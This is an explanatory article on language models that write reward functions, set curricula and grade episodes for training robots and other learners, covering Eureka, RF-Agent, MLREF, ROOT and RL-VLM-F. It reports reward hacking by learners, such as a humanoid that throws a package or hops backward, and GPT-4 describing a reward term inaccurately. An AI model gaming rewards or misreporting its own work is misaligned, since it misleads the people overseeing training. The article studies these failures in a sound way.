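# Using language models to supervise the training of robots and other AI systems

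## The decisions in a training run, and which of them a language model can take

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it more often does what scored well. Engineers use it to train robot controllers and game-playing programs, and in the later stages of making language models. People used to write the scoring rule, pick the tasks and check the results. Since about 2023, researchers have been handing parts of that work to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The language model then supervises the training of a learner, which may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a smaller language model.

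### A hand that learns to turn a cube

The Shadow Hand is a robot hand with five fingers. In a standard simulated exercise, it starts with a cube on its palm and has to turn the cube to a target orientation using its fingers and wrist. In *Isaac Gym* (2021), which describes a physics simulator from NVIDIA, a controller sends the hand 20 joint positions sixty times a second. The policy is the rule that picks those positions from the current state of the hand and the cube. It is a neural network whose weights start out random, so at first the hand twitches and the cube falls off.

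One attempt is an episode. It ends when the cube falls or the time runs out. At every step a piece of code, the reward function, computes a number from the state of the simulation, and the training algorithm tries to raise the sum of these numbers over the episode, counting later ones for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ is the discount factor. *Isaac Gym* sets γ to 0.99 for this kind of network, so a reward sixty steps (one second) away counts for a little over half as much as an immediate one.

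To update the policy, the algorithm collects a batch of episodes with the current version and estimates, for each action, whether it was followed by more reward than the policy usually earns from that situation. It then shifts the weights to make the better-than-usual actions more probable, discards the batch and collects another. The simulator runs up to 16,384 copies of the hand in parallel on one graphics processor, and the hand can manage ten successful turns in a row after five minutes of training. A full run takes about an hour, compared with roughly 14 hours with 256 copies. A bad reward function therefore wastes only about an hour, which is a large part of why it is practical to let a language model try dozens of them.

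### Why the reward is not the goal

The obvious choice for the reward function is code that measures the goal itself. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) scores the cube task by counting consecutive successes, where a success means the cube is within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of its target. A measure like this, which records whether the learner did the task, is called the task metric. One could use it directly as the reward, giving a point for each success and nothing otherwise.

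A hand with a random policy almost never scores. If every episode earns zero, no action looks better than usual and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason engineers rarely train on such sparse metrics. Engineers instead write a denser reward, for example a few points at every step for a smaller angle between the cube and its target, and a penalty for dropping the cube. Adding rewards for partial progress is called reward shaping.

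A training run then has two scores on different scales, the reward and a measure of success at the task. *ISyHand* (2025) compares robot hands on a simulated cube task. Three hands finish training with rewards of 15,000 to 17,000 and medians of 69 to 71 successful turns in a row. A flat version of one of them gets a reward of 13,000 to 14,000 and a median of 60 turns. The two scores move together here, as the designer of a shaped reward hopes, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this because it uses only the reward.

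The designer wants the reward function R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training under R produces and F is the task metric. A reward quite unlike F can be the best choice, but it can also steer the learner away from the goal. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A reward for walking like a human helps the robot get started, but may then keep it from finding a faster gait that no human would use.

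Reward hacking is the more serious version, in which the learner finds a way to collect reward, or to raise a benchmark score, without doing what the designer wanted. Booth and colleagues use a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the task metric counts how many of its 200 steps it spends not hungry. Drinking is a useful intermediate step, so a designer might well reward it. But if a hungry agent with no thirst earns at least as much as a fed one, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink until the episode ends, without ever eating.

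This mistake is common. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent in this same grid world, and 53% of them wrote at least one reward function whose best policy was not the intended behaviour. The experts tended to consider how good each situation was compared with the others. But the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode, so a modest reward the agent collects repeatedly can outweigh a large one it collects rarely. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Inverse Reward Design* that one should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind, and not as a definitive statement of it.

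The task metric is also a formula that somebody wrote, and it can differ from what the designer has in mind. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automatic reward writing, includes two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, each with its own score. The paper reports that two simple scripts, one that makes the robot hop facing backward and one that makes it rock in place, earned scores comparable to those of the trained policies. The designer's intent, the metric that stands in for it, and the reward that trains the learner are therefore three separate things.

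### The decisions, one by one

Before language models, the engineer or the benchmark's author decided what counts as success. The definition can differ even for the same task. For "open the cabinet door", the metric in Ma and colleagues' experiments requires an opening of more than 0.39 on the simulator's scale, while Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, require at least 0.35. A language model that takes over this decision reads the task description and writes the test itself.

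Designing the reward function was also the engineer's job, and it was tedious. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. A language model can take over this job, as GPT-4 does in Eureka. It receives a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and returns a reward function as a short program.

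Another decision is the curriculum, which is the set of tasks and their order. People have long automated parts of it with fixed rules. *Isaac Gym* trained a four-legged robot on rough ground with a rule that moved it to harder terrain whenever it had mastered the current level, but researchers had designed the levels and written the rule. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote the rewards, but the researchers decided that a hand should first learn to bring a pen to random orientations and only then learn to spin it. A language model that takes over the curriculum decides what the learner should practise next, and when.

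Grading an episode is trivial for the cube because the simulator stores its exact orientation, which one line of code can check. No such number exists for a robot folding a shirt, so people watched the attempts and judged them. A grader model can replace these people, and it is often a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. In one method that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers, such a model gets frames from evenly spaced moments of an attempt and rates how far the robot completed the task. The grades can be unreliable: in the same study, the image model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers found out only because they looked at the clips themselves.

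Researchers have watched for cheating more by habit than by a set method. They see the reward climb while the metric stays flat, or they play back a few recordings and notice that the robot is hopping backward. A language model can take on this job by reading the logs, the reward code or the recordings and reporting signs of cheating. Delegating the job is awkward because the same model may have written the reward or graded the episodes, and it can miss the same problem again when it checks for cheating.

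The remaining decisions concern the training code, which sets the algorithm, its settings, the length of a run, and when to stop and start again. Engineers tuned these along with the reward, and the two are hard to separate. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by how well agents did under them, then changed the algorithm or one of its settings and found that the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A model allowed to change only the reward therefore has to fit it to settings that somebody else chose. In Eureka, people had tuned those settings to suit the human-written rewards. Letting a model take over the training code as well means giving it permission to edit files, start runs and use computing time.

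### How much the person gives up

A person can hand over more or less of any of these decisions to a language model. The person hands over the least when the model proposes and the person chooses. One variant of Eureka comes close to this. In each round, GPT-4 writes a single reward function, a person watches and judges the resulting humanoid, and GPT-4 uses the person's comments, given in everyday language, for its next attempt.

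In the standard form of Eureka, people supply the task metric at the start, and GPT-4 makes the choices during the search. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, the program trains a policy under each, and the metric determines which one GPT-4 revises next. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls methods of this type "supervised", meaning that the search has access to the benchmark's score.

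A person can also leave the choice of success metric to the language model. In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, a language model reads a description of the robot and the goal, proposes a way to measure success and turns it into code. It does this three times, and LEARN-Opt picks the best reward function in each round by a vote among the three resulting programs. The search uses no human definition of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this type of method "unsupervised" and puts methods that rely on a vision-language model's ratings in the same group.

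Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks. On most of them, LEARN-Opt's best result from ten runs was about as good as Eureka's or better, even though LEARN-Opt was given no metric to aim at. Both systems' average results were worse than that of the simulator's own reward function. The researchers also used metrics they had written themselves to identify the best of the ten runs. When they added those metrics to the search, the average result improved clearly on two tasks and slightly on two more. A model can apparently build a usable metric for simple control tasks, though a human-written one still helps where it exists.

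One project can mix these arrangements. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote the reward, people supplied the metric for judging it, and people alone designed the curriculum. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a system is "automated" unless they also know which decisions it automates.

### What "more capable" means here

A language model can direct the training of a hand that it could not control itself. GPT-4 produces text, has no practice in moving fingers, and could not write out 20 joint positions sixty times a second. Yet in Ma and colleagues' experiments, a simulated Shadow Hand learned to spin a pen for many cycles in a row, using a reward function that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers' two-stage curriculum.

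When people call the supervisor model more capable than the learner, they mean that it knows more and reasons better. It has seen many reward functions, can read the simulator's code and pick out the variables that matter for spinning a pen, and can guess from a table of training statistics which reward term is hindering learning. But it is the policy, a small network that can do nothing else, that learns to spin the pen. If the learner is a smaller language model, the supervisor is usually better at the learner's task too, which changes what it can teach and check.

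### What the evidence has to settle

Any estimate of the time saved by delegation has to include the work people do to make it possible. Cardenoso and Caarls spared the user from writing a metric, but they prepared a written description of each robot by hand, partly from the simulator's source code. The method also needs ten runs, and the cost of computing them offsets some of the saving.

The fair comparison for a language model's judgement is with that of experts, who get rewards wrong about half the time in a toy problem, so the bar is lower than it might seem. The model's judgement still has to be checked against a metric or human ratings that it neither wrote nor saw, because a good score on the model's own metric shows only that its reward function and its metric are consistent with each other.

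When a reward function is written in code, an engineer can read it line by line to see what the learner is rewarded for. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems in which a model gives only scores. Those systems provide no formula to read, so the engineer has to infer what earned a high score from the episodes that received one.

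## Writing the reward function

Most methods in which a language model writes reward code change one part of Eureka, a method by Ma and colleagues. Eureka uses GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with a prompt that contains no advice about particular robots or tasks.

### The search, step by step

To write a reward function, GPT-4 first needs the quantities the function can use and their names in the simulator. For the cube task, these quantities include the cube's orientation and the positions of the fingertips. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations and puts it into the prompt, next to a short description of the task. The script leaves out the rest of the code, including any existing reward function, which saves money and keeps the simulator's internals out of the prompt.

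Under the remaining instructions, which are the same for every task, the language model must write a Python function that returns the total reward and, separately, the value of each component. The function may use only input variables that the simulator has. The instructions also suggest passing components through an exponential, with a named constant that sets its steepness.

GPT-4 answers this prompt 16 times independently, partly because some of the programs it writes crash. If four out of five crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. On every task, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

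Eureka then uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one policy from scratch under each working reward function. It keeps the reward function whose policy scores highest on the task metric.

The metric shows that a reward function did badly, but not why. Eureka therefore also writes a summary of the training run, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of every reward component at regular points during training, along with the success count and episode length. Eureka then adds fixed advice that GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. If a component barely changes, the algorithm can't optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should bring it into a similar range.

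One published log is from a humanoid learning to run. The reward was the sum of a speed term, exp(speed), and a posture term, exp(torso height). During training, the speed term rose from 1 to 204 while the posture term stayed close to 3.3. GPT-4 pointed out that posture had little influence and changed the speed term to exp(speed/5), which is about 3 at the speed where the old term was about 200. GPT-4 also added a penalty for using energy, and the score on the task metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

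Each new round starts from the best reward function of the previous one. GPT-4 receives the original prompt, that reward function and its summary, but not earlier attempts, and writes 16 revisions. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward function from any of them. A search can get stuck on a mediocre first idea, so Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each environment, or 400 candidates (5 × 5 × 16). One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

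### One reward function, line by line

The Eureka paper prints a reward function for the cube task together with the changes GPT-4 made to it. Its main component rewards the hand for bringing the cube close to the target orientation:

rotation term = exp(−c · d)

Here d is the orientation error, and the constant c sets how steeply the term falls. The term is 1 when the cube is perfectly aligned and shrinks towards zero as the error grows. GPT-4 began with c = 20 and later raised it to 30. At an error of 0.1, the increase cuts the term from e⁻² = 0.135 to e⁻³ = 0.050.

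The code computes this error from quaternions, the sets of four numbers that the simulator uses to store orientations. It multiplies each of the cube's four numbers by the target's corresponding number, adds up the products, and computes d = |sum − 1| / 2. For an angle θ between cube and target, the sum is cos(θ/2), so an error of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, not the 0.1 radians used in the task metric.

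| Angle to target | Error d | Term with c = 20 | Term with c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° (about the limit for success) | 0.0007 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.017 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 74° | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| 90° | 0.146 | 0.053 | 0.012 |

The larger constant hardly changes the reward for a cube that is nearly in place, but it removes most of the reward for one a quarter turn off, so the hand gains relatively more by finishing the turn. Raising the constant much further would bring back the problem of sparse rewards, because a hand far from the target would earn almost nothing whatever it did.

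The formula can also give a perfectly aligned cube the largest possible error. Every orientation has a second quaternion with all four signs reversed, and the error occurs if the simulator uses that one.

GPT-4's first version of the second component, which concerns the fingertips, was backwards. It measured the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest fingertip and added it to the reward, so the reward increased as the fingers moved away from the cube. This probably did limited damage, since five centimetres of distance added only 0.05, while the rotation term could reach 1. The revised version rewards closeness using exp(−10 · distance), limited to values between 0 and 1, which gives 0.61 at five centimetres and 0.37 at ten.

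GPT-4's last change was a penalty for spinning the cube too fast, which gave the final formula:

reward = 0.5 · rotation term + 0.3 · distance term − 0.2 · spin penalty

The spin penalty is zero up to an angular speed of 0.5 and exp(−5 · (speed − 0.5)) above that. This is also backwards, because the penalty shrinks as the cube spins faster. It is nearly 1 just above the limit, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and below 0.001 at a speed of 2.

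The same mistake appears in a search log for the cube task, where GPT-4 describes the new term as a penalty for large angular velocities. After the change, the hand's score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 successful turns in a row, though chance may explain the increase because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate. The search doesn't depend on GPT-4 describing its code correctly, because it keeps whichever candidate scores best. GPT-4's explanation of a reward function can be wrong, so anyone who wants to know what the function does should work through its formulas.

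### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten types of robot. Nine tasks come from Isaac Gym, including the cube, a running humanoid, a hovering drone and an arm that opens a cabinet. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which two Shadow Hands have to work together, for example to throw and catch an object or twist the cap off a bottle. The expert rewards were the reward functions included in the benchmarks, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised much about them.

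According to the paper's abstract, Eureka's rewards outperform the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks. This figure appears to include ties. In the results section, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%.

The other headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%. It comes from this score:

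normalised score = (E − S) / |H − S|

E is the task metric after training with Eureka's reward, H is the metric after training with the expert's, and S is the metric after training directly on the task metric. A score of 0 means the reward was no better than this sparse signal, and 1 means it matched the expert's. The average gain of 52% corresponds to a score of about 1.5. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without the upper limit, a single task could dominate the average, since one of the cabinet rewards scored 11.98. The lower limit hides how far below 0 the worst results fell.

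In further tests of Eureka, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% when GPT-4 received only the task metric and not the values of the reward's components, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32, so revising the rewards helped more than generating extra first attempts. On average, the rewards were worse than the experts' in the first round and surpassed them only in later rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, Eureka still matched or beat the experts on most Isaac Gym tasks.

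### Methods with less search

Language to Rewards, which Yu and colleagues published earlier in 2023, gives the language model much less freedom. One model fills in a template of fixed sentences, such as a statement that one named object should be close to another. A second model turns these sentences into calls to small prewritten reward functions, and the reward is the sum of their outputs. People have to prepare the template and the functions for each robot, but can then reuse them for many tasks.

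Ma and colleagues rebuilt this method for their own tasks and based many of the ready-made functions on parts of the expert rewards, which should have helped it. It did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and much worse on complex ones. For pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, it produced six equally weighted reward terms for bringing pairs of things together, such as the kettle's handle and the bucket's handle. The trained policy succeeded in 7% of attempts. Eureka had more candidates to choose from overall, but it was already ahead after its first round, when each method had written 16.

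Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, lets the model write free-form Python, as Eureka does. A person watches the trained policy and comments on it, and the model revises the code in response, with no automatic search driven by a metric.

A later comparison makes Eureka's lead over these methods look less secure. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) ran all three methods with the same model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on seven walking and running tasks, and scored the results with measures computed from the simulator's state. Text2Reward beat Eureka on six of the seven tasks. Language to Rewards beat Eureka on five, although both nearly failed on one of these. On HalfCheetah, a standard task in which a simulated two-legged runner should run forward as fast as possible, Text2Reward scored 7.08, Language to Rewards 6.50 and Eureka 1.79.

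Each method used its own number of candidates and its own way of choosing among them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. In both papers, the researchers also had to reimplement the competing methods, and the ranking depends on how well they did it.

### How fair the comparison with experts was

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues describe as reaching human-level reward design, relied on a task metric that people supplied. It selected its candidates by that metric, and the paper reports its results on the same one. The main results use the best of five searches, so each is the best of up to 400 candidates. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Ma and colleagues partly corrected for this by training five new policies under the final reward and averaging their scores, so a reward that had won through one lucky training run would score lower. This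 doesn't help if the reward exploits a flaw in the metric, as with the humanoid that scored well by hopping backward, because the flaw raises the new scores too.

In these experiments, Ma and colleagues took each expert reward from the benchmark unchanged, whereas Eureka could search through many candidates and discard hundreds of failures. Another of their experiments suggests that this difference matters. They gave Eureka the expert's reward to start from on several two-handed tasks, and on all of them the result beat both the expert's reward and the reward Eureka wrote from scratch. On the kettle task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The experts had apparently picked useful quantities to reward but combined them badly. An expert who could train and compare 400 versions might also have fixed this, but nobody tested that.

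The training settings, on the other hand, favoured the experts, because people had tuned them for the human-written rewards. Changing the settings can change how reward functions rank, so Eureka might have done even better with settings tuned for its own rewards.

Eureka did less well in an outside replication. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran it with GPT-4o and 80 candidates per task on seven of the Isaac Gym tasks. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert rewards on five tasks and fell short on two, the running humanoid and a four-legged robot called Ant. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, they fell short on four. This is good evidence that a capable language model, given a sound metric and enough training runs, can equal an expert's reward on most of these tasks. It is still unclear whether the model would win with the same number of attempts as the expert.

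### Searching with a longer memory

Eureka builds each round on the single best reward function so far and discards the rest, even if the runner-up contains a promising idea. RF-Agent keeps all attempts in a tree. Each node holds one reward function, the idea behind it, its score and the training summary, and the node's children are revisions of that function.

To decide which node to revise next, RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play board games. It moves down the tree from the top, choosing at each step the child with the highest value of

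(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 · log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Q measures how well this reward function and its descendants have scored, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely visited (N counts the visits), so the search explores those too. The last term, v, comes from the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early on, when nearly every candidate scores zero and the metric can't separate them. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so later steps concentrate on branches that have already scored well.

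The language model can also revise a reward in more ways than in Eureka. It can change a function's structure or only its constants, borrow components from high-scoring functions elsewhere in the tree, use the history of revisions that led to the current version, or write a function intended to differ from those already in the tree. The search still requires as many training runs as before. Gao and colleagues gave every method 80 candidates on the Isaac Gym tasks and 512 on ten two-handed tasks, and they name the repeated training as the main limitation.

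Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep components instead of whole functions. Their method maintains a pool of small pieces of reward code, which they call modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

In each round the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. A module's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment of it and partly on how closely its value followed the task metric during training, allowing for a delay between the two. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool. A full MLREF run uses 81 training runs, about as many as one Eureka search.

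Both papers report large gains in the normalised score, but much of the gain comes from one task. On the cabinet task, the expert reward gets 0.11 and the sparse signal 0.04, so the formula divides by 0.07. MLREF's score of 0.997 then becomes a normalised score of almost 14, compared with 1 to 2.5 on most other tasks. Neither paper describes an upper limit like the one Ma and colleagues used. The last column of the table shows the averages without the cabinet task, recalculated from the published task scores.

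| Experiment | Method | Average, seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RF-Agent stays ahead without the cabinet. Its advantage is clear with the weaker model and small with the stronger one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the cabinet puts Eureka first. (They took the expert and sparse scores from Gao and colleagues instead of measuring them again, so the last three rows are safe to compare only with each other.)

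The results on the two-handed tasks are also inconclusive. Gao and colleagues found that RF-Agent did much better than Eureka. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison, Eureka did slightly better, with an average success rate of 66% to RF-Agent's 65%. MLREF averaged 71%, although it had the best result on only two of the ten tasks.

The choice of language model may matter more than the design of the search. Liu and colleagues removed parts of MLREF one at a time and measured its performance on three tasks. It kept 73% of its original score without the module pool and 53% without the steps in which the model analyses the task and the results. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, with GPT-4o left it with only 41%.

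The same experiment shows the danger of choosing a reward function by a noisy score. Liu and colleagues used short training runs during the search and much longer ones for the final test. The cut-down versions of MLREF often picked a reward that scored well in the short runs but did worse in the long ones. With the full method, the reward that scored best in the search also scored best in the final test on all three tasks.

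### Letting a model watch the result

All of these searches depend on numbers, which can leave out what matters to the user. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it gently to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. Because the package reached the target, the metric counted this as a success, and the training statistics showed no sign of a problem.

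Their Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5, which can read images as well as text. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package, and writes reward functions with one component per subtask. After training, it watches videos of every policy, scores each subtask between 0 and 1, and explains the score. The candidate with the highest average score is selected, and GPT-5 then revises the list of subtasks and the reward code.

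In one round, GPT-5 noticed that the humanoid was leaning its upper body against the box instead of using both hands. It rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact strength of the weaker hand, so pushing with its chest instead of both hands earned the humanoid no reward. The task metric could not have prompted this change, because the humanoid was already delivering the package every time.

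Lee and colleagues compared their method with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, using the same model and computing budget. They measured success and alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. On the tabletop tasks, their method had a success rate of 90% and an alignment score of 0.95, compared with 87% and 0.87 for Eureka, and 74% and 0.68 for the benchmark's own shaped rewards. On the humanoid tasks, their method had an alignment score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's.

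The success rates are stronger evidence than usual because the Reward Design Agent never used success to choose a winner. The alignment scores call for more caution because another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, assigned them after watching the videos. If GPT-4.1 and the agent's model overlook the same faults, the scores are too high.

In a test on two of the tasks, adding the videos to a version of Eureka raised its alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82, which was most of the method's gain in alignment. The method trains only 20 or 40 policies per search, compared with up to 80 in one of Ma and colleagues' original Eureka searches, but reducing the candidates per round from eight to one lowered the success rate on these two tasks from 100% to 20%. Lee and colleagues also report a weakness of rewarding subtasks separately. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from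 trying to throw it.

ROOT combines video feedback with a tree of past experiments. Before each new attempt, one copy of the language model proposes which earlier reward to revise and how. A second copy searches the records for reasons the proposal might fail, and a third decides. A separate video model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes what the trained robot does. When the budget runs out, ROOT compares these descriptions with the user's request and returns the policy that fits best.

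The memory of past experiments appears to matter a great deal. When Sadikoglu and colleagues removed it, average gait accuracy on three tasks that asked for a particular gait fell from 51% to 11%. When they also removed the video feedback, it fell to 2%. They ran each final policy three times but did not repeat the searches, so some of this difference could be luck. On the two tasks where they measured resource use, ROOT used less training compute than Eureka but sent more requests to language models.

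ROOT came first or second on all seven tasks by measures computed from the simulator. A panel of three video models gave it an average of 4.14 out of 5 for following the instruction, compared with 3.56 for Language to Rewards, the best of the five older methods. However, the panel gave Language to Rewards 4.61 for a trotting robot dog that scored 9.8% on a measure combining survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, which casts doubt on the panel's ratings. Human viewers showed a weaker preference for ROOT, choosing its behaviour over that of the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons across three gaits.

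### When there is no task metric

Some tasks have no usable metric to start with. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a program that wins races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while driving fairly. (The first author is a different Ma from Eureka's.) They note that a formula for good sportsmanship may be no easier to write than the reward itself. Sony already had such a driver, GT Sophy, which had beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined its reward function over a long period, so it was a demanding comparison.

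The set-up gives the language model less information than Eureka does. The game's code is too large and scattered to include in a prompt, so GPT-4o gets only a commented list of the available variables, which the researchers tidied up for this use. It has to rely on its general knowledge of cars and racing for the rest.

Judgements of video replace the task metric. After each round of training, GPT-4.1 receives footage and driving data from two of the new drivers at a time and says which one is better. It does this for every possible pair, so six drivers would need 15 comparisons. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a ranking. It gives each driver a strength b and assumes that driver i beats driver j with probability

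exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

The drivers are ranked by the strengths that best fit the answers, and the top driver's reward function goes into the next round. A person also watches this driver and describes its faults in plain language, and GPT-4o uses these comments to revise the reward function. In the experiments, this person was one of the researchers.

The comparisons have a second use. Training is so expensive here that the Gran Turismo team wanted to discard bad reward functions before training on them. They stored all earlier pairs of drives together with GPT-4.1's preferences. A new reward function can score these old drives immediately, and the system checks how often it favours the same drive as GPT-4.1 did:

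alignment = (2 × agreements − comparisons) / comparisons

A reward function that agrees with GPT-4.1's preferences on 80 out of 100 pairs scores 0.6, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Only the highest-scoring candidates go on to training. The filter has no data in the first round, and in later rounds it favors reward functions that match GPT-4.1's preferences, even when those preferences are mistaken.

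Even with the filter, a search is slow because a full training run for a driver like GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The team cut the runs during the search to a fifth of that length, reused driving data from the previous round's winner to speed up learning, and trained only the final drivers in full. The study covers one car on one track.

The team reports that the resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, and that the same system could produce new driving behaviours from a text description. They ran ten searches, with uneven results. The paper gives finishing positions for all ten, for the best five and for the single best, but compares driving style in detail only for the best five. A user with their own task would have to find out which searches had failed, and without a metric they would again have to watch the drivers or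 trust the model that ranked them.

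## Setting tasks and judging whether the learner succeeded

In the Gran Turismo searches, a model's judgment of the driving replaced the task metric, but the drivers still learned from reward code. A model can also supply the reward itself by judging what the learner did, without a hand-written formula. This helps when code can't easily measure what matters. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding cloth, where reward code would have to track many points on the fabric, and the relevant points change from one fold to the next. On a real robot, even the position of a cube may be noisy or unknown.

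When a simulator provides the measurements needed to calculate a reward, reward code is usually the better choice because it takes almost no compute. Isaac Gym's 16,384 simulated hands each move sixty times a second, so they need nearly a million rewards per simulated second. Lee and colleagues, who built the Reward Design Agent, point out that large reward models take a lot of compute to run in such simulators. Designers therefore often have a large model judge each episode once, or train a small network to imitate its judgement at every step.

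A grader can decide whether an attempt succeeded, pick the better of two attempts, or score an attempt against a written rubric. A success verdict is the easiest to use because the reward is just 1 or 0. It suits tasks with an obvious end state and learners that already succeed sometimes. A comparison suits cases where every attempt is still bad, but it has to be converted into a number first. A rubric score is already a number and gives partial credit, provided someone can describe what partial success looks like.

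An older approach skips the verdict and measures how well an image matches the task description. A model such as CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, which one can treat as arrows, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (text · image) / (|text| · |image|)

This reward takes little compute but is crude. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots it for an expert's demonstration, where it should rise as the task nears completion, and finds that it follows the expert's progress only loosely.

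### Picking the better of two images

RL-VLM-F starts with a random policy and a random reward network. While the learner practises, the program stores camera images. From time to time it draws random pairs of them and prompts an image model to describe and compare each pair in free text. The program then returns this text to the model, which outputs 0 if the first image better achieves the goal, 1 if the second does, or −1 if it detects no difference. The program discards the pairs labelled −1. Only the description of the goal changes from task to task.

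The reward network gives each image a number. The program trains the network with the Bradley–Terry formula used to rank the Gran Turismo drivers, with these numbers in place of the drivers' strengths. If the network gives image A a 2 and image B a 1, the formula puts the probability that A is better at 0.73. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the image model's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the image model chose A and 1.31 if it chose B. A choice to which the network gave a low probability therefore changes the network more. After each round of updates, the program recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

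Wang, Sun and colleagues tried this on seven simulated tasks, which were balancing a pole, three tasks for a robot arm, and three with cloth, rope or a glass of water. They used Gemini Pro to make the comparisons, except on the cloth task, where it did poorly and they used GPT-4V instead. RL-VLM-F beat the alternatives on all seven tasks, while image-text matching solved only the pole task. The researchers also trained learners on comparisons computed from the benchmarks' own reward functions. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these learners on every task except the cloth one. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the benchmark's reward function rewards grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

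The image model chose correctly more often than not on every task. It was most reliable when the two images showed very different amounts of progress, and much less reliable when the images were nearly alike. The resulting rewards were noisy but good enough to learn from.

Asking the same model to score single images between 0 and 1 worked worse than asking it to compare two images on all seven tasks. For opening a drawer, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because most of the model's scores were 0 and the network learned to predict 0 for everything. Comparisons avoid this problem because, even when both images show failures, one usually shows the drawer a little further open.

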